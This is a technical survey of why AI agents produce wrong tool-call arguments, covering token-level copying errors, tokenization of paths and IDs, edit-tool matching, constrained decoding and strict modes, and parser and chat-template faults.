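1. **When to copy.** CopyGen finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also appears in the source. If the run is long enough (the training used a threshold of five tokens), a small network decides whether to start copying.
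2. **How far to copy.** A second network proposes a length. For scientific articles with Qwen3-8B, the median proposal was 197 tokens.
3. **When to stop.** CopyGen runs the proposed tokens through the model and computes each one's source margin. A third network adds a correction, which raises the margin where the model seems about to drift and lowers it where the string should end. CopyGen then accepts tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin isn't above zero. The median accepted length was 140 tokens.

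CopyGen raised average accuracy across the four tasks and three small models from 51.9% to 70.3%. On random keys, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 74.8% for Qwen3-4B, from 67.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.8% to 100% for Ministral-8B. CopyGen also produced output about 15 times faster on average because it can emit many tokens at once, though the speedup for code was much smaller.

The correction to the margin accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Without it, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.5%, versus 60.3% for the model alone. Adding 1 to every margin raised its score on random keys from 67.2% to 71.2%. A fixed increase can't help much because it makes the model more likely to continue both where it is about to drift and where it should stop.

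CopyGen is less suited to the short strings in most tool calls. A path may be only six or seven tokens long, so the model would have written most of it before the run of matching tokens reached five. CopyGen also can't detect whether the model has started on the right string. If the agent starts writing the path of the shop's old payment file by mistake, CopyGen will help it copy that path exactly.

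### What length does to a copy

Long strings give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it copies each token correctly with probability $p$, and the tokens are independent, the chance of getting all $n$ tokens right is $p^n$. With $p = 0.998$, an assumed value, the results are

$$0.998^{24} \approx 0.95, \qquad 0.998^{200} \approx 0.67$$

An error rate of one token in 500 would put an error in about 5% of 24-token IDs and a third of 200-token keys. An agent that had to write the same 24-token ID in ten calls would get all ten right only 62% of the time.

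The assumption of independence is wrong in several ways. Errors aren't spread evenly, because the model picks most tokens by a large margin and only a few are fragile. A 200-token key with 190 safe tokens and 10 that the model gets right 96% of the time would be copied correctly about 66% of the time, almost the same as before. But the risk would depend on the number of fragile tokens rather than the length. A short ID with two fragile tokens would be riskier than a long path with none.

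A model also finds the string and stops at its end only once per copy, so the risk of error in those two steps doesn't grow in proportion to the string's length. An agent that picks the wrong customer from a list will copy the wrong ID whether it has 4 tokens or 40.

Repeated attempts aren't independent either. If the software always picks the top-scoring token, the model will make the same mistake again in the same context. In a real run, the context changes after each call, which may help or hurt, because each earlier copy of the string gives the model another example to follow, whether it's right or wrong.

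### How a tokenizer cuts a path

Most language models use some form of byte-pair encoding to divide text into tokens. To build the vocabulary, software starts with single bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs together in a large collection of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this many thousands of times. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer ones remain in pieces. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's public tokenizer o200k_base divides "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".

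Before it applies these merges, o200k_base splits the text with a fixed pattern, and no token can cross the splits. A run of letters can take one space or punctuation mark in front of it, two or more punctuation marks in a row usually form their own piece, and digits go into groups of up to three. The table shows how this first split treats a real path from Django, a Python web framework. (The symbol ␣ stands for a space.)

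| Where the path appears | First split |
|---|---|
| At the start of a line | `django` · `/db` · `/models` · `/sql` · `/compiler` · `.py` |
| After a space | `␣django` · `/db` · `/models` · `/sql` · `/compiler` · `.py` |
| After a quotation mark that starts a line | `"django` · `/db` · `/models` · `/sql` · `/compiler` · `.py` |
| After the folder `/testbed` | `/testbed` · `/django` · `/db` · `/models` · `/sql` · `/compiler` · `.py` |

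The path has at least six tokens, and probably not many more, because its parts are common words in code. Only the first token changes with the context, but the model has to treat `django`, `␣django` and `/django` as the same name.

Escape characters can also change the middle of a path. A Windows path such as `src\payments` splits into the tokens `src` and `\payments`. JSON requires each backslash to be doubled, so the path becomes `src\\payments`, which splits into `src`, `\\` and `payments`. An agent that reads the path with one backslash in a folder listing and writes it with two in a tool call can't copy the tokens it saw.

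*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) uses the same effect. Commas and spaces between letters often merge with the letters into new tokens, but adding quotation marks makes each letter a separate token.

The same rules split the shop's two paths into `src`, `/payments`, `/client`, `.py` and `src`, `/payment`, `/client`, `.py`. A person would see only a missing "s", but for the model the whole second piece is different. Depending on the vocabulary, the model makes this mistake either by choosing the wrong whole token or by leaving out a short one.

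Random IDs break into much smaller tokens. *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors* (Bhayani, 2026) gives the example of a UUID, a standard format for random identifiers, that begins `a3f9c1e2-88b4-4d1e-9c77`. Because letters and digits can't share a token, these 23 characters become 21 tokens. The Django path has 32 characters and far fewer tokens. Long numbers split into larger groups of digits, but the grouping depends on where the number starts. 11211 becomes `112` and `11`, and an extra digit at the front would change both groups.

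Tokenizers also split rare names into pieces, though they differ in how they do it. In examples from *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), "Helsinki" is one token for Qwen and Llama, three for Phi (`Hels`, `ink`, `i`) and four for Mistral (`H`, `els`, `ink`, `i`).

More tokens don't necessarily make a string harder to handle. *StringLLM* (2024) found that models processed hashes, random-looking strings of letters and digits, more accurately than some other strings, and attributed this to hashes being split into shorter tokens. A model has direct access to a character that has its own token, but it must have learned the spelling of a longer token. Shorter tokens may therefore create more chances for error while making an error less likely at each one.

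### Does tokenization cause copying errors?

Some indirect evidence comes from tests in which models change the letters in a word. Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to insert an "a" after every "e" in "intelligence", and it answered "intellaigenca". Ignorance of spelling doesn't fully explain the problem, since a smaller model, Gemma2-9B, correctly spelled out 97.4% of 814 one-token words. Xiong and colleagues found that models did better when they split a word into letters, changed the letters and then put the word back together step by step. When models put it together in one go, they tended to revert to a familiar word.

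An agent might similarly correct a file name without saying so. If a project contains a misspelled file called `recieve_order.py`, a model may write `receive_order.py` because it has seen the correct spelling far more often. This is plausible but uncertain, because these tests used old models and asked them to change letters, which is a different task from copying.

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing this on tool calls. To identify which model is behind an agent, the researchers searched for strings that some models can put into a tool call and others can't. One was `ID-892` with an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, after the hyphen. GPT-4o usually copied it into valid JSON. Llama-3 models often wrote a raw line break after the invisible character, which made the JSON invalid. When the parser rejected the call, Llama-3-8B frequently cut the ID short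 and failed again, while Llama-3-70B more often escaped the line break and recovered.

The team measured how differently two tokenizers cut a string. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the sets of positions where they place boundaries, the distance is

$$D = 1 - \frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|}$$

Phi's tokenizer, for example, splits "Helsinki" after the fourth and seventh letters, while Mistral's splits it after the first, fourth and seventh. They share two of the three boundaries, so the distance between the two tokenizations is 1/3. Across the test strings, this distance correlated at 0.54 with the difference in failure rates between models from different families.

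That is moderate evidence that tokenization matters for strange strings, but models with different tokenizers also have different training, which could explain part of the correlation. Models from the same family do tend to fail alike at first. From the first outcome alone, the researchers couldn't distinguish Llama-3-8B from Llama-3-70B, or the two Qwen-2.5 models from each other. We would expect this if the shared tokenizer were responsible, but the models in each family also have similar training. The researchers chose the strings to provoke failures, so the results don't measure how often models get ordinary IDs wrong.

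No published experiment seems to have changed only how ordinary file paths are divided into tokens and counted the copying errors. Such an experiment is possible. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) divides the same prompts into different tokens and uses typos as a comparison, but its tasks are exam questions, arithmetic and programming. Shan and colleagues count wrong paths, but they don't separate copying errors from other causes.

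DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 99.2% on copying random keys, even though the keys are long and break into many small tokens. This also limits how much tokenization can explain. If a model that copies this well writes a wrong path, it has more likely picked the wrong path or written one from memory than miscopied the right one.

### Repeated text

Repetition causes errors even in models that copy random text almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues had leading models copy three kinds of strings: random letters, long runs of the same letter (about 100 on average) and a single letter repeated throughout. Accuracy on the repeated strings fell as they got longer. The models sometimes stopped early or wrote far too many letters.

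This fits the way induction heads work. In a run of 500 identical letters, the last few tokens look the same everywhere, so the model can't use them to tell how much of the run it has copied. It has to track its position some other way.

Guo and colleagues also proved a limit for one class of models, in which position affects attention only through a term that stops changing beyond a certain distance. Because computers round numbers, adding one more identical token to a long enough run has no effect on the model's prediction. If such a model gets the last letter of the run right, it will then keep writing that letter. Making the network wider doesn't help. Most current models encode position differently, so the proof doesn't cover them, but small models with other common designs also failed in their experiments.

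Paths and IDs rarely contain such long runs, but milder repetition is common. A log may list dozens of IDs with the same first twelve characters, or a file may contain several nearly identical blocks of code. Once the model has copied the shared part, that text matches several originals and no longer shows which one the model was copying. This may be a more common source of wrong arguments than unusual tokens, though Guo and colleagues didn't test it.

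### Long values held in memory

An agent with a long history may not have the right string in its context, because many systems store old conversations separately and retrieve parts when needed. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such memory systems with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each of 400 tasks, the user left out details given in earlier conversations, and the model had to fill in a tool's arguments from memory.

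Models did fairly well with numbers and with strings of up to 30 characters. Accuracy fell sharply for complex values, which include web addresses, postal addresses, other long strings and nested data. Shen and colleagues put long values that come out shortened or with wrong characters in a separate category called lossless retention failures.

Some of these errors aren't strictly copying errors. A memory system that summarises conversations may have damaged a web address before the model saw it. A nested value also has more parts to get wrong, even if the model copies each part well.

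Failure to retrieve the right memory was a bigger problem. Shen and colleagues scored arguments with F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong values, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best ordinary retrieval method scored 30.7. When they gave the model the correct memories, the score rose to 53.8, but many arguments were still wrong. Most systems did worse when the evidence was in the second quarter of the history than when it was near the beginning or end. In one system, F1 fell from about 36 to 25.

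### Edit tools that need an exact copy

Coding agents probably need to copy text exactly most often when they use edit tools. In the shop example, the agent has to supply `TIMEOUT = 30` exactly as it appears in the file. Real edits often require copying several lines, including every space of indentation. If one character differs, the tool reports that it can't find the text.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that this error was more common in unsolved tasks and in weaker models. The usual causes were formatting and small differences in the text.

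*CODESTRUCT* (2026) tested an edit tool that doesn't require the agent to copy the old code. The agent names a function, such as `SQLDeleteCompiler.as_sql`, and the tool replaces the whole function with new code. A matching tool lets the agent read a function by name. The table compares this approach with ordinary text editing on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks.

| Model | Failed edits per task, text → by name | Tasks solved, text → by name |
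|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 → 0.10 | 66.0% → 67.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.13 → 0.25 | 60.4% → 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.91 → 0.22 | 61.2% → 66.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.91 → 1.09 | 19.6% → 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 → 10.2 | 14.8% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2 → 12.0 | 13.2% → 13.0% |

The count of failed text edits includes more than copying errors. It combines cases where the tool couldn't find the text with cases where it found the text in more than one place, and in the latter the agent may have copied correctly but included too little. *CODESTRUCT* attributes most of the failures to problems with exact matching, but also reports that neither specific error message appeared in the logs. The small Qwen models still averaged 10 to 12 failed edits per task when they had no old code to copy, so much of their trouble was with using the tools at all.

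These failures seem to have done little harm to the strongest model, GPT-5. With the new tools, it had 88% fewer failed edits but solved only six more of the 500 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5-nano solved twice as many tasks with the new tools as without them, even though its failed edits increased. It improved mainly because it less often gave up without changing the code.

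Another way to reduce failures is to make the edit tool less strict. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries up to nine ways of matching the old text. It starts with an exact match, then ignores differences such as trailing spaces, indentation or escape characters. Two of the later methods look for a block with the right first and last lines and accept a middle that is only partly similar.

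Looser matching can turn a rejected call into a silent argument error. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a comparison of edit formats, exact matching always worked on clean edits but succeeded in only 17.6% of more difficult cases. Fuzzy matching, which accepts similar text, succeeded in 97.7% of them. With a cautious policy, exact matching never changed the wrong place. When the tool took the first match it found, 2.0% of edits went to the wrong place without an error. Fuzzy matching also became less safe when an edit had several parts, because each part gave the tool less text to match.

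The tool's description can also encourage more careful copying. *AT-AT* (2026), a system that improves tools automatically by studying agents' runs, rewrote an edit tool's description to say that after a failed match the agent should re-read the file and copy the exact bytes. This is sensible because the file may have changed since the agent last read it.

An edit can fail even when the agent copies the text correctly. *Better Models*, a blog post about a coding tool called Pi, describes how Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields to edit calls. Pi rejected these calls, although the edit itself was usually correct.

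### Replacing long strings with short ones

The surest way to prevent copying errors is to design the harness so the model doesn't have to copy long strings. If a search returns ten customers with UUIDs, the harness can number them 1 to 10 and keep a table of the real IDs. The model then writes `3`, and the harness replaces it with the matching UUID before running the tool.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports, without giving figures, that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with numbers starting from 0, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks. Bhayani also recommends plain integers, but his reason is that models invent plausible UUIDs. That is a different error from miscopying one, though short numbers should help with both.

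Short aliases should make errors rarer, but a larger share of the remaining errors will go unnoticed. A miscopied UUID almost never belongs to another record, so the tool will normally reject it. But if the model writes `4` instead of `3`, it gets a real customer, and nothing warns it of the mistake. Each number also has to keep referring to the same customer. If a second search renumbers the customers, an old `3` in the agent's reasoning text will point to the wrong person.

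Names avoid some of this, because `bonding_station` is short in tokens and hard to confuse with `packing_station`. Another solution is to add a short check to each number. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Can Bölük, posting as _can1357, 2026) reports better results from 15 models after changing only the edit tool. The tool labels each line with its number and a short code derived from the line's content, such as `4#WB` (an example from nwyin's *Hashline vs Replace*). The agent gives the label instead of repeating the line. If the agent gets the number wrong or the line has changed, the code usually won't match. With two letters chosen from 26, for instance, a wrong line would pass by chance about once in 676 times.

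According to a summary by Septryana (2026), Grok Code Fast 1's accuracy in Bölük's test rose from 6.7% to 68.3% with the new edit tool, while Grok 4 Fast was no more accurate but used 61% fewer tokens. Grok Code Fast 1's gain is too large to reflect copying alone. At 6.7%, the model had probably not learned to use the old edit format, so the new tool may have helped mainly by being easier to use.

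## What does constrained decoding fix, and what does it leave?

Constrained decoding stops a model from writing a call that breaks the tool's schema, so it prevents nearly all malformed calls. It doesn't check whether a well-formed call contains the right values. In a 2026 test, two models that already wrote valid calls got exactly as many right with the constraint as without it. A third model often wrote malformed calls, and the constraint seems to have turned most of these into valid calls that were still wrong.

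### How the mask works

Before the model writes anything, software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text can come next at each point in a call. It then takes these steps for every token:

1. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software looks up which tokens could still lead to a valid call, given the text so far.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This step is the mask.
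4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then picks a token.

If a field requires an integer, for example, the grammar allows a digit at the start of the value but not a quotation mark. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula. In simplified notation, let $p(v)$ be the model's probability for token $v$, and let $A$ be the set of tokens that the grammar allows at this point. The new probability is

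$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in A]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{u \in A} p(u)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v \in A]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other.

Suppose an agent in a factory like Chethan's has to look up the bonding station, whose identifier is `S4`. The schema lists the valid identifiers, but the model is more likely to write `BOND-1`, which doesn't exist. The probabilities here are made up, and each identifier counts as one token for simplicity.

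| Candidate | Before the mask | After the mask | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `BOND-1` | 0.70 | 0 | Does not exist |
| `S1` | 0.15 | 0.50 | Exists, but is the wrong station |
| `S4` | 0.10 | 0.33 | Correct |
| `S2` | 0.05 | 0.17 | Exists, but is the wrong station |

Here $Z = 0.30$. If the software always picks the top token, the call now contains `S1`, and the agent receives real data about the wrong station.

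The mask raised the probability of the correct identifier from 0.10 to 0.33 and that of a wrong but valid one from 0.20 to 0.67. Dividing by $Z$ scales both by the same factor, so a valid answer is still twice as likely to be wrong as right. At a single position, then, the mask can't improve the choice among valid values.

The mask also takes only the next token into account. If the list included a storeroom called `BONDED-STORE`, the grammar would allow the token `BOND` because it begins a valid value. Once the model had written `BOND`, it could only finish with `BONDED-STORE`, even if it had given that value almost no probability. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, cites several attempts to correct this distortion.

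### Lists, patterns and plain strings

The more narrowly the schema describes an argument, the more errors a grammar can rule out. A developer could declare the station's identifier as any string, as a string that matches a pattern, or as one of a fixed list of values (`enum` in a JSON schema).

| Declaration | `BOND-1` | `S9`, which does not exist | `S1`, the wrong station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any string | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
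| The letter S and one digit | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| `S1`, `S2`, `S3`, `S4` or `S5` | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

A schema pattern does little to prevent copying errors. It can require a UUID, but a UUID with one wrong digit still has the right form.

A list also helps because the model can usually read it. OpenAI's interface, for example, adds the tool definitions to the model's instructions. In Chethan's test, listing the real identifiers eliminated invented ones, and that may be largely because the model could read the list.

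A list of allowed values suits a factory with five stations better than a shop with 100,000 customers. A coding agent also creates files, so a list of existing paths would block correct calls that create new ones. One compromise is to build the list from the agent's latest search results. OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends leaving an argument out of the tool and filling it in with code when the software already has the value, so the model can't get it wrong.

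### Errors that a grammar can and can't prevent

| Error | Example | Effect of the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent tool | `edit_document` instead of `edit_file` | Prevents it |
| Wrong argument name | `file` instead of `path` | Prevents it if the schema bans extra fields |
| Wrong type | `"two"` instead of `2` | Prevents it |
| Missing required field | No `path` | Prevents it unless the output stops early |
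| Value that is not on a list | `BOND-1` | Prevents it |
| Invented value in a plain string field | `path_to_local_copy` | None |
| Wrong value that exists | The shop's old payment file | None |
| Wrong choice of tool | Searching instead of editing | None |
| Unnecessary call | Searching for a known answer | None, or makes it more likely |

The errors in the top half are the ones that tend to produce an error message, but they are a fairly small share of the errors agents make. In Shan and colleagues' count of 2024 coding runs, only 12.7% of the confirmed faults broke a tool's schema. Most of the others were wrong paths or Python names, which a grammar would accept as ordinary strings.

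### What commercial interfaces guarantee

OpenAI's interface didn't guarantee valid JSON until 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Software for open-weight models could enforce it before then. Anthropic introduced its version of the feature as a beta in November 2025, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). The general release followed in February 2026.

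In *Strict tool use*, Anthropic promises that each call names a real tool and that its arguments fit the schema. Without strict mode, a booking tool that needs the number 2 might receive `"two"` or `"2"`. The guarantee applies only to tools the developer marks as strict, with a maximum of 20 per request.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists exceptions:

- A refusal takes precedence over the schema.
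- A limit on output length can cut a response off before it is complete, as apparently happened to some of the spreadsheet agents' calls.
- A value from a list may come back with different capitalization, without an error.

The grammar also can't enforce numerical limits or string lengths. A developer who wants to allow 1 to 10 passengers has to list all ten numbers, as in one of Anthropic's examples.

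OpenAI's strict mode gives a similar guarantee, but the default depends on the API. The Responses API turns strict mode on when it can convert the schema to the required form. Otherwise, it still accepts the request but falls back to "best effort", and the response shows that strict mode is off. The Chat Completions API leaves strict mode off unless the developer asks for it. The guarantee covers only supported models and schema features.

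Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* says that calls will fit the schema in ANY mode, where the model has to call a tool in every response. In AUTO mode, the model can also answer in plain text. Cohere offers a strict option too.

None of these companies guarantees that the values in a tool call are correct. Anthropic tells developers that strict mode removes the need to "validate and retry tool calls", but this is true only for calls that would violate the schema. Google recommends confirming important calls, such as placing an order, with the user.

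### Do valid calls become correct calls?

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested constrained decoding with version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each model answered 40 requests in each of five runs, with and without a schema constraint. A program checked whether each call had the expected function and arguments, without running the call.

| Model | Valid calls, free → constrained | Correct calls, free → constrained |
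|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 100% | 54.5% → 54.5% |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls every time, so constrained decoding had no invalid calls to fix, and their many wrong calls stayed wrong. For Qwen, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. Verma suggests that the gain in correct calls came from calls that had the right content in the wrong format, but didn't track individual calls to confirm this.

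The test is small, these models are old, and Verma left out a fourth model because the scoring software couldn't read its format. But the result for Llama and Mistral matches the formula's prediction, because a mask that never removes the model's chosen token can't change the call. Masking should also make little difference for newer models that rarely break a schema.

### When the right answer is to call nothing

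Constraints can also force a model to call a tool. If the grammar allows only tool names, the model can't decline, even if none of the tools are suitable. Google's ANY mode and OpenAI's "required" setting work this way.

Lee tested a milder version that still let the model decline. The test paired each of 200 user requests with two lists of ten tools. One list included a suitable tool, and the other didn't, so the right answer for the second list was "None". Lee gave the requests in English and Korean to Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

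Each model answered in three ways: freely, with a stop at the end of the first line, and with the same stop plus a mask that allowed only the ten names and "None". The table shows the percentage-point change from free to masked answers.

| Model | Language | Correctly declined | Chose the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
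| Qwen3-1.7B | English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

With constrained decoding, the models got better at choosing tools but usually worse at declining to use one. One possible reason is that a model can decline in many ways in free text, such as "No tool fits", but the mask allows only "None" alongside ten tool names. In an exploratory analysis, the mask's effect on an item depended on how much of the first token's probability it removed, but only when it removed about half or more.

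The middle condition shows that the mask didn't cause all of these changes. Most of Qwen3-4B's gain in choosing tools came from stopping after one line, probably because its longer answers mentioned several tools, which the scoring counted as wrong. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered correct refusals by 20.0 points and the mask raised them by 19.5, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown almost no effect.

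Lee also examined 698 cases in which the mask turned a wrong answer into a correct "None". In 545 of them (78%), the earlier output contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the mask repairs output but doesn't improve judgment. That fits most cases, but in the other 153 the model may have changed its answer.

These results apply less directly to strict mode in commercial interfaces. There, the grammar constrains the arguments only once the model starts a call, so the model can still answer in text unless the developer forces a call. Even without a mask, models differ greatly in how often they decline to call a tool. In Verma's test, Llama and Mistral wrote correct calls almost equally well, but Llama declined 79% of requests that no tool could help with and Mistral only 46%.

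A constraint can also block every tool call. Lee describes a 2026 study by Li, Zhang and Lv in which open-weight models had to answer in JSON. The grammar never allowed the angle bracket that begins a Qwen-style tool call, and the models went from always calling a tool to never calling one. Anthropic avoids this problem by exempting tool calls from the grammar it uses for final answers.

### The constraint tax on small models

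*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how much accuracy small models lose when they have to follow a schema. In the main test, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters were each given 1,000 simple problems. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in another a grammar forced the output to be a JSON object containing only the answer.

The grammar raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The practical loss was much smaller, because many of the correct answers produced without the grammar were in JSON that software couldn't use. The share of outputs that were both usable and correct fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. One model, SmolLM2-1.7B, was more accurate with the grammar.

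In Ray's second test, which is closer to real tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calls to a calendar tool. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, every call was valid and 91.5% were correct. With the grammar, every call was valid but only 48.0% were correct. All 104 wrong calls had the wrong meeting length, and in 102 of them that was the only mistake. In one case, the user asked for 30 minutes and the call booked 180.

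Verma found similarly uneven losses in accuracy on school mathematics problems. Enforcing JSON, rather than just asking for it, lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.9% for Qwen3-8B but from 80.5% to 55.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### When constraints help

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the mask itself is not to blame for such losses. Suppose the correct answer $y^*$ is $T$ tokens long and satisfies the constraint. Its probability under the mask is

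$$q(y^*) = \frac{p(y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq p(y^*)$$

where $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at position $t$. No $Z_t$ can be more than 1, so the correct answer can only become more likely, as `S4` did in the factory example.

The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. Ray's main test probably changed the reasoning, because its schema had only an answer field and left no room to work out the problem. Accuracy fell most in two-step arithmetic, from 32.2% to 5.3%. The lack of room for reasoning could also explain Llama's loss of accuracy in Verma's mathematics test.

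The calendar result is harder to explain. The model already wrote valid calls every time, so with the same prompt a mask should have had little to remove. The grammar may have forced the fields into an unusual order, or the software that ran the model may have had a fault. Ray didn't isolate the cause, but found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which software ran it. The 43.5-point loss is therefore good evidence that a particular setup can go badly wrong, but weaker evidence that constrained decoding generally hurts performance.

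Nguyen and colleagues also compared constrained and free answers after identical reasoning. The task was to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint required exactly four letters. Accuracy rose with the constraint for all six models in this comparison, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Across the team's experiments, constraints that ruled out impossible answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. But the length of the answer is a useful hint that most tool arguments don't come with. The closest equivalent is a list of valid identifiers.

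The simplest way to keep constrained decoding from lowering accuracy is to let the model reason freely and apply the grammar only to the call. In a small test by Ray with four models, 40.7% of answers were correct with this approach, compared with 26.8% when the grammar allowed only an answer. Anthropic's grammars already leave the model's thinking unconstrained, and the function-naming template in *Brief Is Better* also puts some text before the call.

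*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) tests the effect of constraining part of a model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B had up to five tries at each of 100 difficult questions. After a wrong answer, it diagnosed its mistake either in free text or as a JSON object with one of five error types.

The model answered 50.0% of the questions correctly with free text and 38.0% with the constraint. With the constraint, it missed 23 questions that it had answered correctly with free text, and correctly answered 11 that it had missed (p = .059, so the difference could be chance). The selection of questions also favoured free text, because free reflection had solved 55 of them in an earlier stage.

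Of the first 100 diagnoses, 96 blamed the format of the answer, and on 58 questions the model repeated that diagnosis on every try. Zhou attributes this to the effort of following strict rules, but didn't test that explanation. Every diagnosis was valid JSON, but most seem to have missed the real mistake.

### Fewer rejected calls, more silent errors

Enforcing a schema changes which errors an agent makes more than it changes how many calls are right. Verma's test of Qwen3-8B and Ray's main test provide enough figures to calculate the full breakdown.

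| Test | Output | Invalid | Valid but wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | Free | 15.5% | 32.5% | 52.0% |
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | Constrained | 0% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Ray, three small models | JSON requested | 38.5% | 49.5% | 12.0% |
| Ray, three small models | Constrained | 0% | 88.9% | 11.0% |

In both tests, invalid outputs disappeared and valid but wrong ones became more common. Counting error messages would therefore overstate the improvement. In Ray's test, the count would have fallen to almost zero while the share of correct, usable outputs stayed about the same.

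These tests also gave the model only one try at each output. An agent that receives an error message can often correct its call, but with a mask, the model gets no error message when the value it would have chosen is invalid. This doesn't matter for a missing bracket, because fixing it requires no new information. For `BOND-1`, an error message might have led the agent to look up the right station, whereas the mask could lead it to use the wrong one.

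## How many wrong calls are the fault of the surrounding software?

The share of wrong calls caused by the surrounding software depends on the setup, so there is no general figure. In real coding sessions on Windows, one team found that software between the model and the program had caused 306 of 426 parsing errors (72%). On Linux, the same team found no altered commands among more than 160,000 that a harness had passed straight to the shell. Such faults are rarely visible in logs of agent runs, which usually contain the call and its result but not what the program received.

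A call can go wrong at several stages after the model starts writing it:

1. The server's parser turns the model's output into a tool name and arguments.
2. The harness puts the arguments into a command, adding quotation marks or escape characters.
3. A shell, the program that reads typed commands, splits the command into its parts.
4. The tool interprets the parts it receives.

The server also uses a chat template to turn the conversation, including earlier calls, into the text that the model reads next.

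### Templates and parsers that don't match

The parser must match the tool-call format set by the model's template. In an early test of Kimi K2, vLLM recognised only 218 of more than 1,200 potential tool calls because of three incompatibilities between the model's template and the server. Only 30 other calls were parsed but broke the schema, so bad arguments explain little of the loss. The model's developer now has a test, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, that checks whether companies hosting its models get the expected tool calls and valid arguments.

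Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found similar faults when they compared four servers in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. Qwen2.5-7B's template showed an example call with doubled braces, and the model copied them, so the team's own server detected no calls in 1,734 replies. Another server, llama.cpp, could read the calls. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, llama.cpp failed to parse many calls, and two other servers rejected histories in which the model had made several calls in one turn. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.34 and 0.41 with those three servers and between 0.81 and 0.85 with the team's own.

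Researchers' own parsers can cause errors too. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), the parser sometimes took the first tool named in Qwen3-4B's reasoning text as the model's choice. The original results had 61 errors for this model. After the researchers corrected the parser and gave the model more room to finish, 3 errors remained in 377 calls. The phrase search in the poker study had much the same flaw.

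### The stray marker in gpt-oss-120b's calls

A parsing fault can greatly reduce a benchmark score. When Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified for *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, the model solved 42% of the tasks, compared with the 62% OpenAI had reported. After the team dealt with malformed calls, it solved 64.64%.

The model writes its output as one stream in a format called Harmony. Special markers divide the stream into an "analysis" channel for reasoning, a "commentary" channel for tool calls and a "final" channel for the answer. A tool call's header gives the channel and the tool's name, and another marker opens the arguments.

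In one task, the model wanted to read part of a file in SymPy, a mathematics library:

1. It called `file_read` with the correct path, `/testbed/sympy/core/add.py`, and asked for lines 340 to 380. But a second channel marker followed the tool's name. The parser joined the name, the marker and the next word, "commentary", into one long name, which the harness rejected as invalid.
2. The model assumed that it had used the wrong name. It wrote that the tool was actually called `file_read`, which was the name it had used, and repeated the request. This time the header put the call on the analysis channel, and the harness never ran it.
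3. The model gave up on those lines and searched the folder for a piece of code instead. The search ran.

Gupta and colleagues blame the second failure on the use of the analysis channel, which was the wrong one, but the successful search used it too, so the channel can't be the whole explanation.

The path and line numbers were right both times, but someone who saw only the log would probably conclude that the model had invented a tool name and then changed its plan for no good reason.

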